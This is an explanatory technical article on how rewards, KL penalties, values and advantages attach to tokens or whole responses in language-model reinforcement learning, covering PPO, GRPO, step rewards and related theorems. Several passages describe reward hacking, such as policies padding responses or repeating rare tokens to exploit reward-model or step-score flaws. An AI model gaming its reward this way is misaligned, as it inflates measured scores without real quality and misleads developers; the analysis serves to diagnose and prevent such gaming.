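# Granularity mismatches between reward signals and regularizers in language model reinforcement learning

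## How rewards, penalties, values and advantages attach to a response

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model writes text, a scoring system rates it, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make highly rated text more likely. Developers use it to make models more helpful in conversation, where the rating comes from a model trained to imitate human preferences, and better at mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. Each training run uses a reward for good text, a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, and usually an estimate of how well the text was likely to turn out. A loss combines these and determines how the model's parameters change.

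The reward, the penalty and the loss often apply to different units of text. The unit a signal applies to is its granularity. The reward usually scores a finished response, while the penalty and the loss apply to tokens, which are words or parts of words. This mismatch may let the model earn a high reward without producing a good response. It may also only bias or destabilize training, or have no effect. Telling these cases apart starts with knowing which unit each signal applies to.

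### How a response gets its score

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every next token, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats until it samples a special end token. The response y is the sequence of generated tokens, y_1 to y_T. The policy, π, is the model being trained. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of an earlier version, usually the model just before reinforcement learning began.

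No program can say whether a piece of advice is helpful, so developers train a reward model to predict what people would say. Annotators read two complete responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model is itself a language model, modified to output a single number R(x, y), and it learns to fit these choices through the formula

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

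Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 and the rejected one 1, it assigns probability 0.73 to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.31. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

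An annotator's preference label applies to the whole response and does not show which sentence decided the comparison. The usual reward model also gives the response a single score, which it computes from the network's internal state at the last token. An automatic checker likewise produces one number per response, typically 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward model gives finer rewards by scoring each reasoning step, but it needs step-level labels (correct, neutral or incorrect, in the common scheme that Lambert describes), which a person or an automated method has to produce.

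### One choice or a chain of choices

*CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilizing language model reinforcement learning, defines the two standard ways to describe how a policy generates a response. In the response-level view, the prompt is the state, the entire response is one action, and the episode ends after that action. In the token-level view, each token is an action, and the state s_t is the prompt plus all tokens before position t. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the response-level view as a bandit problem, a term that comes from slot machines, where each pull gives one payout.

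Both views describe the same text. Appending a token to a prefix involves no chance, so the only randomness lies in the policy's own draws, and the log-probability of a response is just the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(y_t | s_t).

The two views share the same objective if rewards and penalties are accounted for correctly. In practice, they differ in where a designer can place those terms. The response-level view allows one reward per response, while the token-level view has a reward after every token, each of which the designer must specify.

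The choice also explains why training language models on preferences rarely involves discounting. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Lambert reports that nearly all implementations of preference training for language models set γ to 1, because the score belongs to the whole response and there is no principled reason to shrink it according to a token's position.

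### The reward vector in PPO

The objective in training on preferences is to maximize

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

and the policy π writes the responses over which both averages run. The second term is the KL penalty. It grows when the policy favors text that the reference policy finds improbable, and β sets its price. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), it keeps responses plausible by the earlier model's standards and guards against the degenerate text that comes from pushing a reward model too far. Lambert describes it as the most popular regularizer in preference training as of 2026. Many developers who train on automatically checked reasoning problems now switch it off, which disposes of any mismatch involving it.

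Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from the era of game-playing agents, calls for a reward after every action. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write out the usual way of supplying one. Let ℓ_t = log π(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t) be the log-ratio of token t. Then

r_t = −β ℓ_t for every token before the last, and

r_T = −β ℓ_T + R(x, y) for the last one.

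Each token receives a penalty for its own drift from the reference model, and the last token also receives the score for the whole response. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) describes the same placement of the score in existing open-source implementations. *Back to Basics* (2024) also says that in PPO, only the end token receives any reward apart from the penalty.

The arrangement assumes that the response finishes. A length limit cuts some responses off mid-sentence, and a reward model trained on few such fragments may score them erratically. Ivison and colleagues gave every truncated response a large negative reward, such as −10, instead of the reward model's score.

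### Values and advantages

The rewards r_1 to r_T are close to zero except at the end, so they are a poor guide to the early tokens. PPO therefore trains a value model V(s_t), which predicts from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. Ivison and colleagues initialized theirs from the reward model's weights and fitted it to the total reward that sampled responses went on to receive. The reward model scores finished text and stays fixed during the run, whereas the value model predicts future reward under the current policy, so its target changes as the policy changes.

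The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than the forecast. Its building block is the change in the forecast across a single token, plus whatever reward arrived there:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), with V set to 0 after the end token.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these surprises from position t to the end, with weights that shrink with distance:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …, or equivalently A_t = δ_t + γλ A_{t+1}.

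The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a token's advantage is only the change in the forecast at its own position, so any error in the value model goes straight into the update. At 1, the advantage is the reward collected from t onward minus the forecast at t, which avoids that bias but has the full variance of a single sampled response. Ivison and colleagues used γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

PPO's loss also works token by token. It multiplies A_t by the ratio ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t)/π_old(y_t | s_t), where π_old is the policy that wrote the response, at most a few updates ago (not the reference policy, which never moves). The quantity to maximize at each token is

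min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t).

The clipping removes any incentive to push a token's probability beyond a band around its old value, commonly 20 percent either way.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024, does without the value model. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give two motives. A value model has to be about as large as the policy, and its estimates become unreliable when the only reward is a 0 or a 1 at the end of a long text. GRPO instead samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores each, and sets

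A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token of response i receives the same A_i. The KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss but still applies to each token. The clipped ratio is also still computed per token, and Shen and colleagues call its pairing with a whole-response advantage a "structural granularity mismatch". A variant called GSPO removes this mismatch by computing one ratio per response.

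### One response through both methods

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the policy writes "It is Canberra." The response has five tokens, counting the full stop and the end token. The checker gives it a reward of 1, and the settings are those of Ivison and colleagues, with β = 0.05, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The log-ratios and values below are invented, and the remaining numbers are calculated from the formulas.

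| Token | Log-ratio | Reward r_t | Value V(s_t) | δ_t | PPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 1.73 |
| is | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.73 |
| Canberra | 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.73 |
| full stop | −0.2 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| end token | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.73 |

"Canberra" has a log-ratio of 1, so the policy assigns it about 2.7 times the probability that the reference policy does, and it receives a penalty of 0.05. The full stop receives a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference policy does. Such bonuses are sampling noise; the KL divergence itself is an average and cannot be negative. The five rewards add up to 0.93, which is the score of 1 minus β times the summed log-ratio of 1.4.

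The value model's prediction jumps from 0.35 to 0.80 once "Canberra" appears, so the largest surprise, 0.40, falls on that token, as a reader would expect. But "is" has the largest advantage. With λ at 0.95, a token's advantage includes nearly the full sum of the surprises after it, so "is" gets credit for the word that follows. A per-token advantage therefore doesn't cleanly measure what the token itself contributed. Long responses have the opposite problem. A surprise 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so the final score affects the advantages of early tokens almost entirely through the value model.

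For GRPO, suppose the policy wrote three more responses to the prompt and all three named the wrong city. The group's rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two of the other three had been correct, the same response with the same reward would have received 0.58. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

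Giving the full stop the same 1.73 as "Canberra" does less damage than one might expect. If all four responses have the same length and open with "It is", those two words receive a push of 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, and the pushes cancel. Only the tokens where the responses differ receive a net push. Comparing responses across the group therefore partly substitutes for a value model's comparisons within a response, but only where responses share a beginning, and long pieces of reasoning soon diverge.

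Step rewards fall between the two. In the version of GRPO that uses them, as Lambert describes it, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalized scores of 0.5, −1 and 1, their tokens receive advantages of 0.5, 0 and 1. The faulty middle step gets zero because the good step after it offsets its negative score.

| Signal | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with step rewards |
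|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | whole response, paid at the last token | whole response | step |
| KL penalty | token, inside the reward | token, inside the loss | token, inside the loss |
| Value | token | none; the group mean stands in | none; group statistics stand in |
| Advantage | token | whole response, copied to each token | step, copied to each token in it |
| Loss | token | token | token |

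No column of the table has the same unit all the way down.

### Gaming, optimization bias and instability

Three different things can go wrong in such a run, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, occurs when a policy raises the measured objective in a way its designers did not want. The test is whether the measured objective rose while the intended quality did not. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because the reward model has a quirk that makes it score them highly. In this example the optimizer works correctly, and the fault is in what the score measures.

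*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) used an early name for the general problem, "objective mismatch". It observed that the reward model, policy training and evaluation are numerically separate, but that engineers assume a rising reward means an improving model. It also noted that reward models typically agreed with held-out human comparisons only 60 to 75 percent of the time. It is a position paper and reports no training runs. The mismatch it describes is between goals, and two signals can serve the same goal or different goals whether or not they share a granularity. The paper discusses granularity mainly in a remark that ordinary language model training predicts single tokens, while almost all evaluations judge the entire output.

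Optimization bias occurs when an update moves the parameters in a direction other than the gradient of the stated objective, so behavior changes without a gain in reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a standard example. With eight responses per prompt, it multiplies the update by about 3 when one response is correct and by 2 when four are, although an objective of average reward contains no such weights. Lambert adds that removing the division has a drawback, since the model may learn the most from prompts with a single success. Some ways of averaging the token losses similarly bias updates by response length.

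Instability means that training stops working. Ivison and colleagues found that training became severely unstable when they sampled 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, which left later updates relying on outdated probabilities and values. They traced this to a value model that converged too slowly to supply reliable advantages. Recomputing the probabilities and values for each smaller batch fixed the problem. This failure does not count as gaming because the policy gained nothing from it.

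Any of these problems can produce the same symptom. Suppose responses double in length during a run. If the reward has stayed flat, the likely cause is a bias in the update. If the reward has climbed but careful readers find the longer responses no better, the policy is exploiting the reward. If responses reach the length limit and the reward collapses, the run has become unstable.

The test requires two measurements, and the measure of quality must be independent of the reward. When Ivison and colleagues lowered β with their smaller reward model, overall benchmark performance dropped considerably, but results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 picks the better of two responses, were best at the lowest β they plotted. The reward model had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so AlpacaEval 2 was not independent of the reward, and using it alone would have hidden the drop.

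Accuracy has a similar limitation. When the reward is itself a check of the final result, accuracy on the training problems is the same measurement as the reward, so a study that measures nothing else can reveal a bias or a collapse but cannot detect gaming. If the reward scores intermediate steps instead, the share of correct final results is a separate measurement, and a gap between the two is direct evidence of gaming.

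## When a per-token penalty and a whole-response reward form one objective

Although PPO applies a KL penalty at every token and a reward only at the end of the response, the two form a single objective that can also be written for whole responses. The proof is short, but it relies on conditions that some common training choices violate.

### Why the two views agree

Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so do log-ratios:

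Σ ℓ_t = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x),

and without discounting, the rewards that PPO attaches to the tokens therefore add up to

R(x, y) − β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)],

which is exactly what a response-level method would assign to the same text in one payment. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* gives the averaged version: the KL divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Ordinary code relies on the same fact. Lambert's sample implementation looks up each token's log-probability under both models, sums the two lists and subtracts.

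Since the totals match for every response, their averages match for every policy, including a bad or half-trained one. The exact gradients match too.

The two views must then share a best policy. Lambert derives it for whole responses. Define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses. The objective for a prompt then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy thus takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales.

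The token view gets there by working backwards from the end of the text. Let V*(s) be the highest expected reward, net of penalties, obtainable from the unfinished response s. Let Q*(s, a) be the same quantity once token a has followed, which is simply R if a is the end token. Then

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β).

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* proves this per-token formula for discount factors below 1, which keep the sums finite in tasks that may never end. Responses have a length limit, so the backward calculation terminates and also works at γ = 1. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that β times a token's log-ratio equals the change in V* that the token causes. *DPO Meets PPO* sums these changes over a response. The intermediate values cancel, leaving R(x, y) − V*(x), which is the response-level formula with V*(x) = β log Z(x).

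An invented example shows that the token-level and response-level calculations agree. Suppose β is 1, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy chooses between two opening tokens, A and B, with equal probability. Its responses are correct 20 percent of the time after A and 80 percent after B. Working backwards token by token, V* is 0.30 after A and 0.86 after B. The best policy therefore reduces the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.36, even though no reward is given at that token. After A, it is correct with probability 0.40, so the probability of choosing A and then being correct is 0.146. The response-level formula gives the same result, 0.5 × 0.2 × e / 1.86 = 0.146.

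Matching the granularities would not remove gaming caused by a flaw in the reward model. If the flaw adds 0.1 to a response's score, then at β = 0.05 the best policy multiplies that response's odds by e², about 7.4, whether the penalty is written per token or over the whole response.

### What breaks the equality

Discounting changes the objective because it shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.999, a score given at token 200 keeps 82 percent of its weight and one given at token 400 keeps 67 percent, so positive rewards favor short responses and negative rewards favor long ones. This rarely matters in practice because preference training almost always sets γ to 1. Setting λ to 0.95 in advantage estimation also shrinks later terms, but it affects the estimate and not the objective. With an exact value model, later temporal-difference errors average zero, so every λ gives the same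 expected advantage.

Dividing the penalty by length does more damage. Suppose a designer charges β times the average log-ratio instead of the sum. Solving for the best policy now gives

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) = T (R(x, y) − μ)/β − 1,

where T is the number of tokens and μ is a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Of two responses with the same reward above μ, the longer one gets the bigger boost. The designer has put a length bias into the objective itself, so a policy that pads its responses to exploit it is gaming the objective, not suffering from a faulty update.

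Truncation is a milder case. The log-ratios of a cut-off response still sum correctly up to the cut, and one can treat the fragment as a complete response. But the reward changes. The PPO pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that reaches the maximum length. At β = 0.05, a deduction of 1 divides the odds of such a response by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The per-token and whole-response forms still give the same objective, but that objective now nearly rules out responses that reach the limit.

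Per-token clipping changes the updates but not the objective. If each of 200 tokens has become 2 percent more likely since the policy generated the response, every token is still within PPO's 20 percent clipping range, but the whole response has become 52 times as likely. A method that clipped the response's ratio would have clipped the update long before that point. Conversely, a token that has become 50 percent more likely can trigger clipping even when changes to other tokens leave the response's probability unchanged. Clipping can therefore bias or destabilize optimization, but it doesn't give the policy a new way to score highly.

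The cancellation in *DPO Meets PPO* requires that appending a token lead to exactly one next state. Tool use breaks this requirement. When a model queries a search engine partway through a response, text that it did not generate enters the context. The log-ratios of the model's own tokens still add up, but the policy cannot make a lucky search result more likely, so the simple formula for π* no longer holds.

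### Does the penalty tax length?

The KL penalty is summed over tokens, so longer responses add more terms and may be penalized more. The following illustrative calculations show when this happens, using β = 0.05 and log-ratios in nats (natural-logarithm units).

| Text | Total log-ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens averaging 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 400 tokens averaging 0.02 | 8.0 | 0.40 |
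| 200 tokens averaging 0.02, then 200 of predictable filler | at most 4.2 | at most 0.21 |
| Declining to stop, once | 0.64 | 0.032 |
| Declining to stop, ten times | 6.4 | 0.32 |

The penalty depends on divergence from the reference policy, so doubling a response's length doubles the penalty only if the average divergence per token stays the same. A token to which the reference policy gives probability 0.999 cannot have a log-ratio above about 0.001, because no probability exceeds 1. Two hundred such tokens add at most about 0.2 to the penalty before it is multiplied by its coefficient. Much padding consists of tokens like these, because the reference policy conditions on the same preceding text as the policy. Once the response contains "In summary", the reference policy also gives high probability to a summary.

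The policy is penalized for continuing where the reference policy would often stop, but this penalty can be small. Suppose that at a natural stopping point the reference policy ends the response with probability 0.5 and the policy does so with probability 0.05. Continuing then has a log-ratio of log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.032 with a coefficient of 0.05. If the policy afterwards writes what the reference policy would have written, the penalty stays at 0.032 whether the addition is 50 tokens or 500. If the reward model overrates the longer response by 0.1, the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

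The policy incurs this penalty only once if there is only one place to stop. If the same choice comes up after each of ten added sentences, the penalty totals 0.32, which is more than the reward gained from the overrating. The penalty is also larger at points where the reference policy is very likely to stop. Where it ends with probability 0.99, continuing adds log(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 nats, or a penalty of 0.23. The policy can therefore lengthen its responses with the least penalty where the reference policy was about as likely to stop as to continue, and where there is plenty of text to add that has high probability under the reference policy.

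Under the formula for π*, a fully trained policy's odds of writing a long response rather than a short one are the reference policy's odds times exp(reward difference/β). Length therefore affects these odds only through the reference policy and the reward. When two responses earn the same reward, the fully trained policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. It can still write longer responses than the reference policy, but only because longer responses scored higher. Experiments that vary β and measure length could test whether real runs behave this way.

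### Text and decisions in the Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the per-token penalty treats parts of a response unequally. They want to explain why reinforcement learning teaches models to correct their own mistakes while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, mostly does not. They divide a response into attempts at a problem and decisions after each attempt to stop or try again. The immediate penalty on an attempt grows in proportion to its length, while the immediate penalty on a decision is constant. For attempts of 100 to 500 tokens, they estimate that the penalty on the attempt is about two orders of magnitude larger. They conclude that the penalty restricts changes in how the model writes solutions but barely restricts changes in how it judges them.

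The argument assumes that a decision takes one token, that log-ratios have about the same size everywhere, and that no clipping occurs. The assumption about size is doubtful because, in the stopping example above, a single decision has a log-ratio of 0.64, as much as 32 tokens of text at 0.02 each. If training changes decisions more than prose, as the hypothesis predicts, the gap narrows. The estimate for text is also an upper bound, since positive and negative log-ratios within an attempt partly cancel.

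A larger problem is that the comparison covers only immediate penalties. The update to a decision depends on everything that follows it, and a decision to try again leads to another attempt with its own long penalty. Zhao and colleagues note in their appendix that the total penalty for trying again grows with the length of the next attempt, and that only the final decision to stop has a total of constant size. They also acknowledge in a footnote that one value function covers both kinds of action. The asymmetry comes largely from counting an attempt as one action and a decision as another. Each token has its own log-ratio, and by the chain rule these add up to the same total however the tokens are grouped.

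In Zhao and colleagues' numerical example, a model asked for 7 × 8 writes 54, tries again, writes 56 and stops. They multiply the log-ratio of each whole result by a length of 8 tokens, although that log-ratio already includes all the result's tokens. With the multiplier, the penalty's pull is 0.186 on the parameter for writing results and 0.079 on the parameter for trying again. Redoing the calculation without the multiplier gives 0.003 and 0.021, so the pull is stronger on the parameter for trying again.

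They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on multiplication. On products of three-digit and six-digit numbers, which were absent from training, the model trained with GRPO scored 90 percent, and the model fine-tuned on examples of self-correction scored 49 percent. On much harder problems, the GRPO model still rejected 40 to 60 percent of its wrong results, while the fine-tuned model's rate fell toward zero. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning improved the model's decisions. It doesn't show much about the penalty's effect, because no run removed the penalty or changed its strength. They also put the KL term in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.001, while the theorem concerns a penalty inside the reward. And they both rewarded and measured correct results, so they had no separate measure of quality that could reveal gaming.

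### A method built on the token view

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* uses the per-token formula as a training method, KLQ. Rearranged, the formula says that the value of choosing token a after prefix s is

Q(s, a) = β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + V(s).

The policy and a value model together therefore define a value, Q, for every possible next token, with no third network. KLQ samples responses, estimates how much net reward followed each token, and adjusts Q toward that estimate by minimizing the squared error. Because Q is computed from the policy's probabilities, fitting Q also changes the policy, so KLQ needs no separate policy loss or clipped ratios. The surprise at each token becomes r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t), where r_t now contains only the reward model's score because the log-ratio in Q accounts for the penalty. For a fully trained policy with exact values, the surprise is zero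 at every token.

The paper proves that these updates match those of a modified PPO if each round solves its fitting problem exactly and the data cover every state and action. The modified version replaces clipping with a second penalty, KL(π‖π_k), for moving away from the previous round's policy π_k. The parameter α controls the strength of this penalty, which is zero at α = 1, the value used in the experiments.

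Those experiments were small. They trained Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and reply in conversations, with each run taking about five hours on four GPUs. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards and similar trade-offs between reward and divergence, as two methods with the same objective should. Yet GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength tested. The comparison used 32 prompts per dataset, with each pair of responses shown in both orders, and the uncertainty intervals were wide. The authors suggest that KLQ's more principled handling of the penalty may explain the preference, but they did not test this. At most, the result hints that two methods can earn similar rewards on one objective and still produce different text.

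### Training that stops short of the optimum

How close a run gets to π* depends on which responses the policy samples. *DPO Meets PPO* has a theorem on how much this can matter even when the optimum is fixed. It compares a learner that receives one score per response with a learner that receives a score for every token. The token scores add up to the same total, so both learners have the same best response to find. With A possible tokens and responses of length H, the first learner may have to try all A^H responses to find it. The second needs at most A^(ξ+1), where ξ is small if a strong language model would give the best response a fairly high probability. For ten tokens, length 20 and ξ = 3, the first learner may need 10²⁰ responses, while the second needs at most 10,000. The theorem describes exhaustive search by learners that cannot generalize from one response to another, so these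 numbers do not transfer to PPO.

The formula for the optimum, π*, also can't be used to decide when to stop training. Lambert describes how, in training against a learned reward, the score usually keeps rising while real quality first improves, then levels off and finally declines. A policy from partway through training may therefore be better or worse than π*.

Using π* to predict whether training will lead to reward gaming can even give the wrong answer. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a million responses, for a reward of 1. Once in a hundred responses, it produces a worthless answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at 0.3. Everything else scores 0. At β = 0.05, π* gives the correct solution 99 percent of the probability and the worthless answer less than 1 percent. But in the first 80,000 responses of a run, the policy would produce the worthless answer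 at least 800 times on average, and the correct one most likely not at all. Training would then reinforce the worthless answer, and the reward would climb toward 0.3 with no gain in quality.

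## Theorems on step rewards and whole-response rewards

A policy that almost never solves a problem learns little from a score given only at the end of the response. Step rewards give it feedback earlier, but adding them can also change which response scores best. One family of step rewards provably preserves the ranking of responses. Other theorems address how much more data a learner needs when it has only the final score.

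### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the safe family, known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to an unfinished response s, and pay the policy an extra reward at each step:

F_t = γ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t).

With γ = 1, the extra rewards over T steps add up to

[Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + [Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + … + [Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_T)] = Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_1).

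Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. If Φ is 0 for every finished response, only −Φ(s_1) remains, which depends only on the prompt. The rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore shift by the same amount, and the best response stays the best. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because in the formula for π*, a constant added to every reward multiplies every numerator by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels it.

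The derivation doesn't require Φ to be accurate. Even a random Φ leaves the optimum unchanged, though it would make training noisier. The natural choice for Φ is the expected final reward, because the policy then receives reward at the step where that expectation changes. PPO already does something similar, because its temporal-difference error δ_t is a shaped reward with Φ = V.

### Paying for changes or for levels

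Suppose the chance of solving a problem starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 over three steps. Each step could be rewarded for the change in the chance (0.1, 0.1 and 0.3) or for the level reached (0.6, 0.7 and 1.0). If the policy inserts filler steps that leave the chance at 0.7, each filler step earns 0 under the first scheme and 0.7 under the second.

| Response | Sum of changes | Sum of levels |
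|---|---|---|
| Three steps, correct | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| One filler step added, correct | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ten filler steps added, correct | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| Ten filler steps added, last step wrong | −0.5 | 8.3 |

The changes always add up to the final outcome, 1 or 0, minus the starting chance of 0.5, so filler earns nothing. If the rewards are levels instead, each filler step earns 0.7, and a padded wrong response earns far more in total than a short correct one. At β = 0.05, one such filler step multiplies a response's odds under π* by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

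Every score in this example is accurate. The gaming comes from summing score levels, so a more accurate scorer would not prevent it. Averaging the scores or taking their minimum would change the reward for padding. Models have gamed step scores in real training runs.

Small changes to the reward can also break the cancellation. Suppose a designer rewards improvements but sets negative changes to zero. A policy that makes a mistake, dropping from 0.7 to 0.4, and then corrects it gets a reward of 0.3 each time it repeats the cycle.

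Normalization in GRPO with step rewards has a subtler effect, because it subtracts the group's average step score from every step's score. If a group did worse than the scorer predicted, its average change might be −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a filler step with zero change would get a normalized score of +0.25. Filler gets a negative score in groups that did better than predicted. An accurate scorer would produce both cases about equally often, but one that consistently overestimates results would encourage padding.

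### Advantages and Q-functions

Developers often score a partial response by having some policy μ finish it many times and measuring the fraction of completions that succeed. This estimates μ's Q-function, the expected reward after a given step if μ finishes the response. Subtracting the expected reward before the step from the Q-function gives μ's advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage is a sound step reward for any μ, but the Q-function may not be.

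The proof for advantages uses the known identity that, when a policy π generates the responses, the expected sum of μ's advantages equals J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected true reward. Training does not change J(μ), so maximizing the sum maximizes J(π). In text, where each step leads to exactly one next state, this is the telescoping sum again with μ's value function as Φ, so the result holds even if μ is a poor policy.

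Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample for the Q-function. In everyday terms, a policy first picks method B or C, with no reward for the choice, and then carries it out well or badly. The policy μ carries out both methods badly, so it earns 0 after B and 1/2 after C.

| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, done well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
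| B, done badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, done well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, done badly | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on summed Q-values chooses C and loses a third of the available reward, because the Q-value of choosing C already includes some of the reward that is counted again at the second step. The counterexample applies only when Q-values are added up as rewards. Using them to compare candidate steps from the same point is harmless, because subtracting the same starting value from each candidate would not change their order.

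### Recovering step rewards from a final score

Jia and colleagues also ask whether a learner needs step labels at all. Their learner has a fixed collection of n responses that one policy, π_off, wrote, each with H steps and a label for the total reward. On half of the data, it finds the step-reward function whose sums best fit the labels. It uses that function to fill in step rewards for the other half, then runs any algorithm that expects them. The reduction adds an error of order

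H^{3/2} √(C log(N/δ) / n),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage: the largest ratio between how often a new policy takes a given step in a given state and how often π_off took it. Under this bound, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many responses for the same accuracy. That is a real cost, but it is polynomial in H. The result assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards and that the true step-reward function is among the candidates.

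Errors on individual steps can cancel in the totals that the learner sees, but a new policy might combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel. The paper's central lemma, on changing from one policy's responses to another's, rules this out when coverage is good.

To see why, suppose the first step is a or b, the second is c or d, and the state before the second step doesn't record the first. The data then contain all four combinations. If the fitted reward is 0.3 too high on a, the totals for a–c and a–d are correct only if it is 0.3 too low on both c and d. For the totals for b–c and b–d to be correct too, it must also be 0.3 too high on b. The errors then cancel in every combination, so no policy can exploit them. The lemma extends this reasoning to H steps and shows that the squared error grows by a factor of at most about H³C. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*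 (2025) contains a tighter version with a much simpler proof.

This argument works only if different beginnings can lead to the same state, which doesn't happen in a language model because the state is the entire preceding text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the level of tokens, covering the steps essentially reduces to covering whole responses. Suppose π_off makes 20 coin-flip choices and the new policy always picks the first option. Then C is 2 if the state omits past choices, but 2²⁰, about a million, if it includes them.

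The bound holds for language models but is useful only when the new policy stays close to the one that generated the data. If the new policy makes each token in a 200-token response 10 percent more likely, the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two policies is about 190 million. If the data come from the reference policy, a KL penalty limits the average logarithm of this ratio, but C depends on its maximum.

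The theorem also covers preference labels, but the error bound then contains a factor of e^{2V}, where V is the range of the reward. At V = 5, this factor is about 22,000. When one response is far better than another, annotators almost always agree, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

### The price of a single score

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how large a fixed dataset must be when each response has only one label. They assume that the label is noisy but correct on average, and that each step reward lies between 0 and 1. Their method needs about H⁴C/ε² responses to come within ε of the best policy. They also prove that, at constant coverage, no method can improve on H⁴/ε² in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. With a reward at every step, the known lower bound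 is H³/ε². Learning from one label per response therefore takes H times as much data, or roughly 20 times as much for 20 steps.

(H⁴ is not worse than the H³ that follows from Jia and colleagues' bound. They scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and on that scale Ren and Xie's figure becomes H².)

The lower bound uses a simple chain with one state and two options per step, where C is at most 2, so poor coverage and uncertain transitions cannot explain the factor of H. The label's noise can span the full range from 0 to H, while any one step contributes at most 1. The factor of H compares worst cases, so the ratio on a particular task may differ.

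*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a similar penalty for training a verifier on final labels, which takes n/ln n times as many labeled examples for chains of n steps. The measured ratio for 20-step chains was 6.7, which matches the formula. The derivation assumes that the chain's steps are not redundant, and the paper recommends treating final labels as equally efficient where nobody can verify that assumption.

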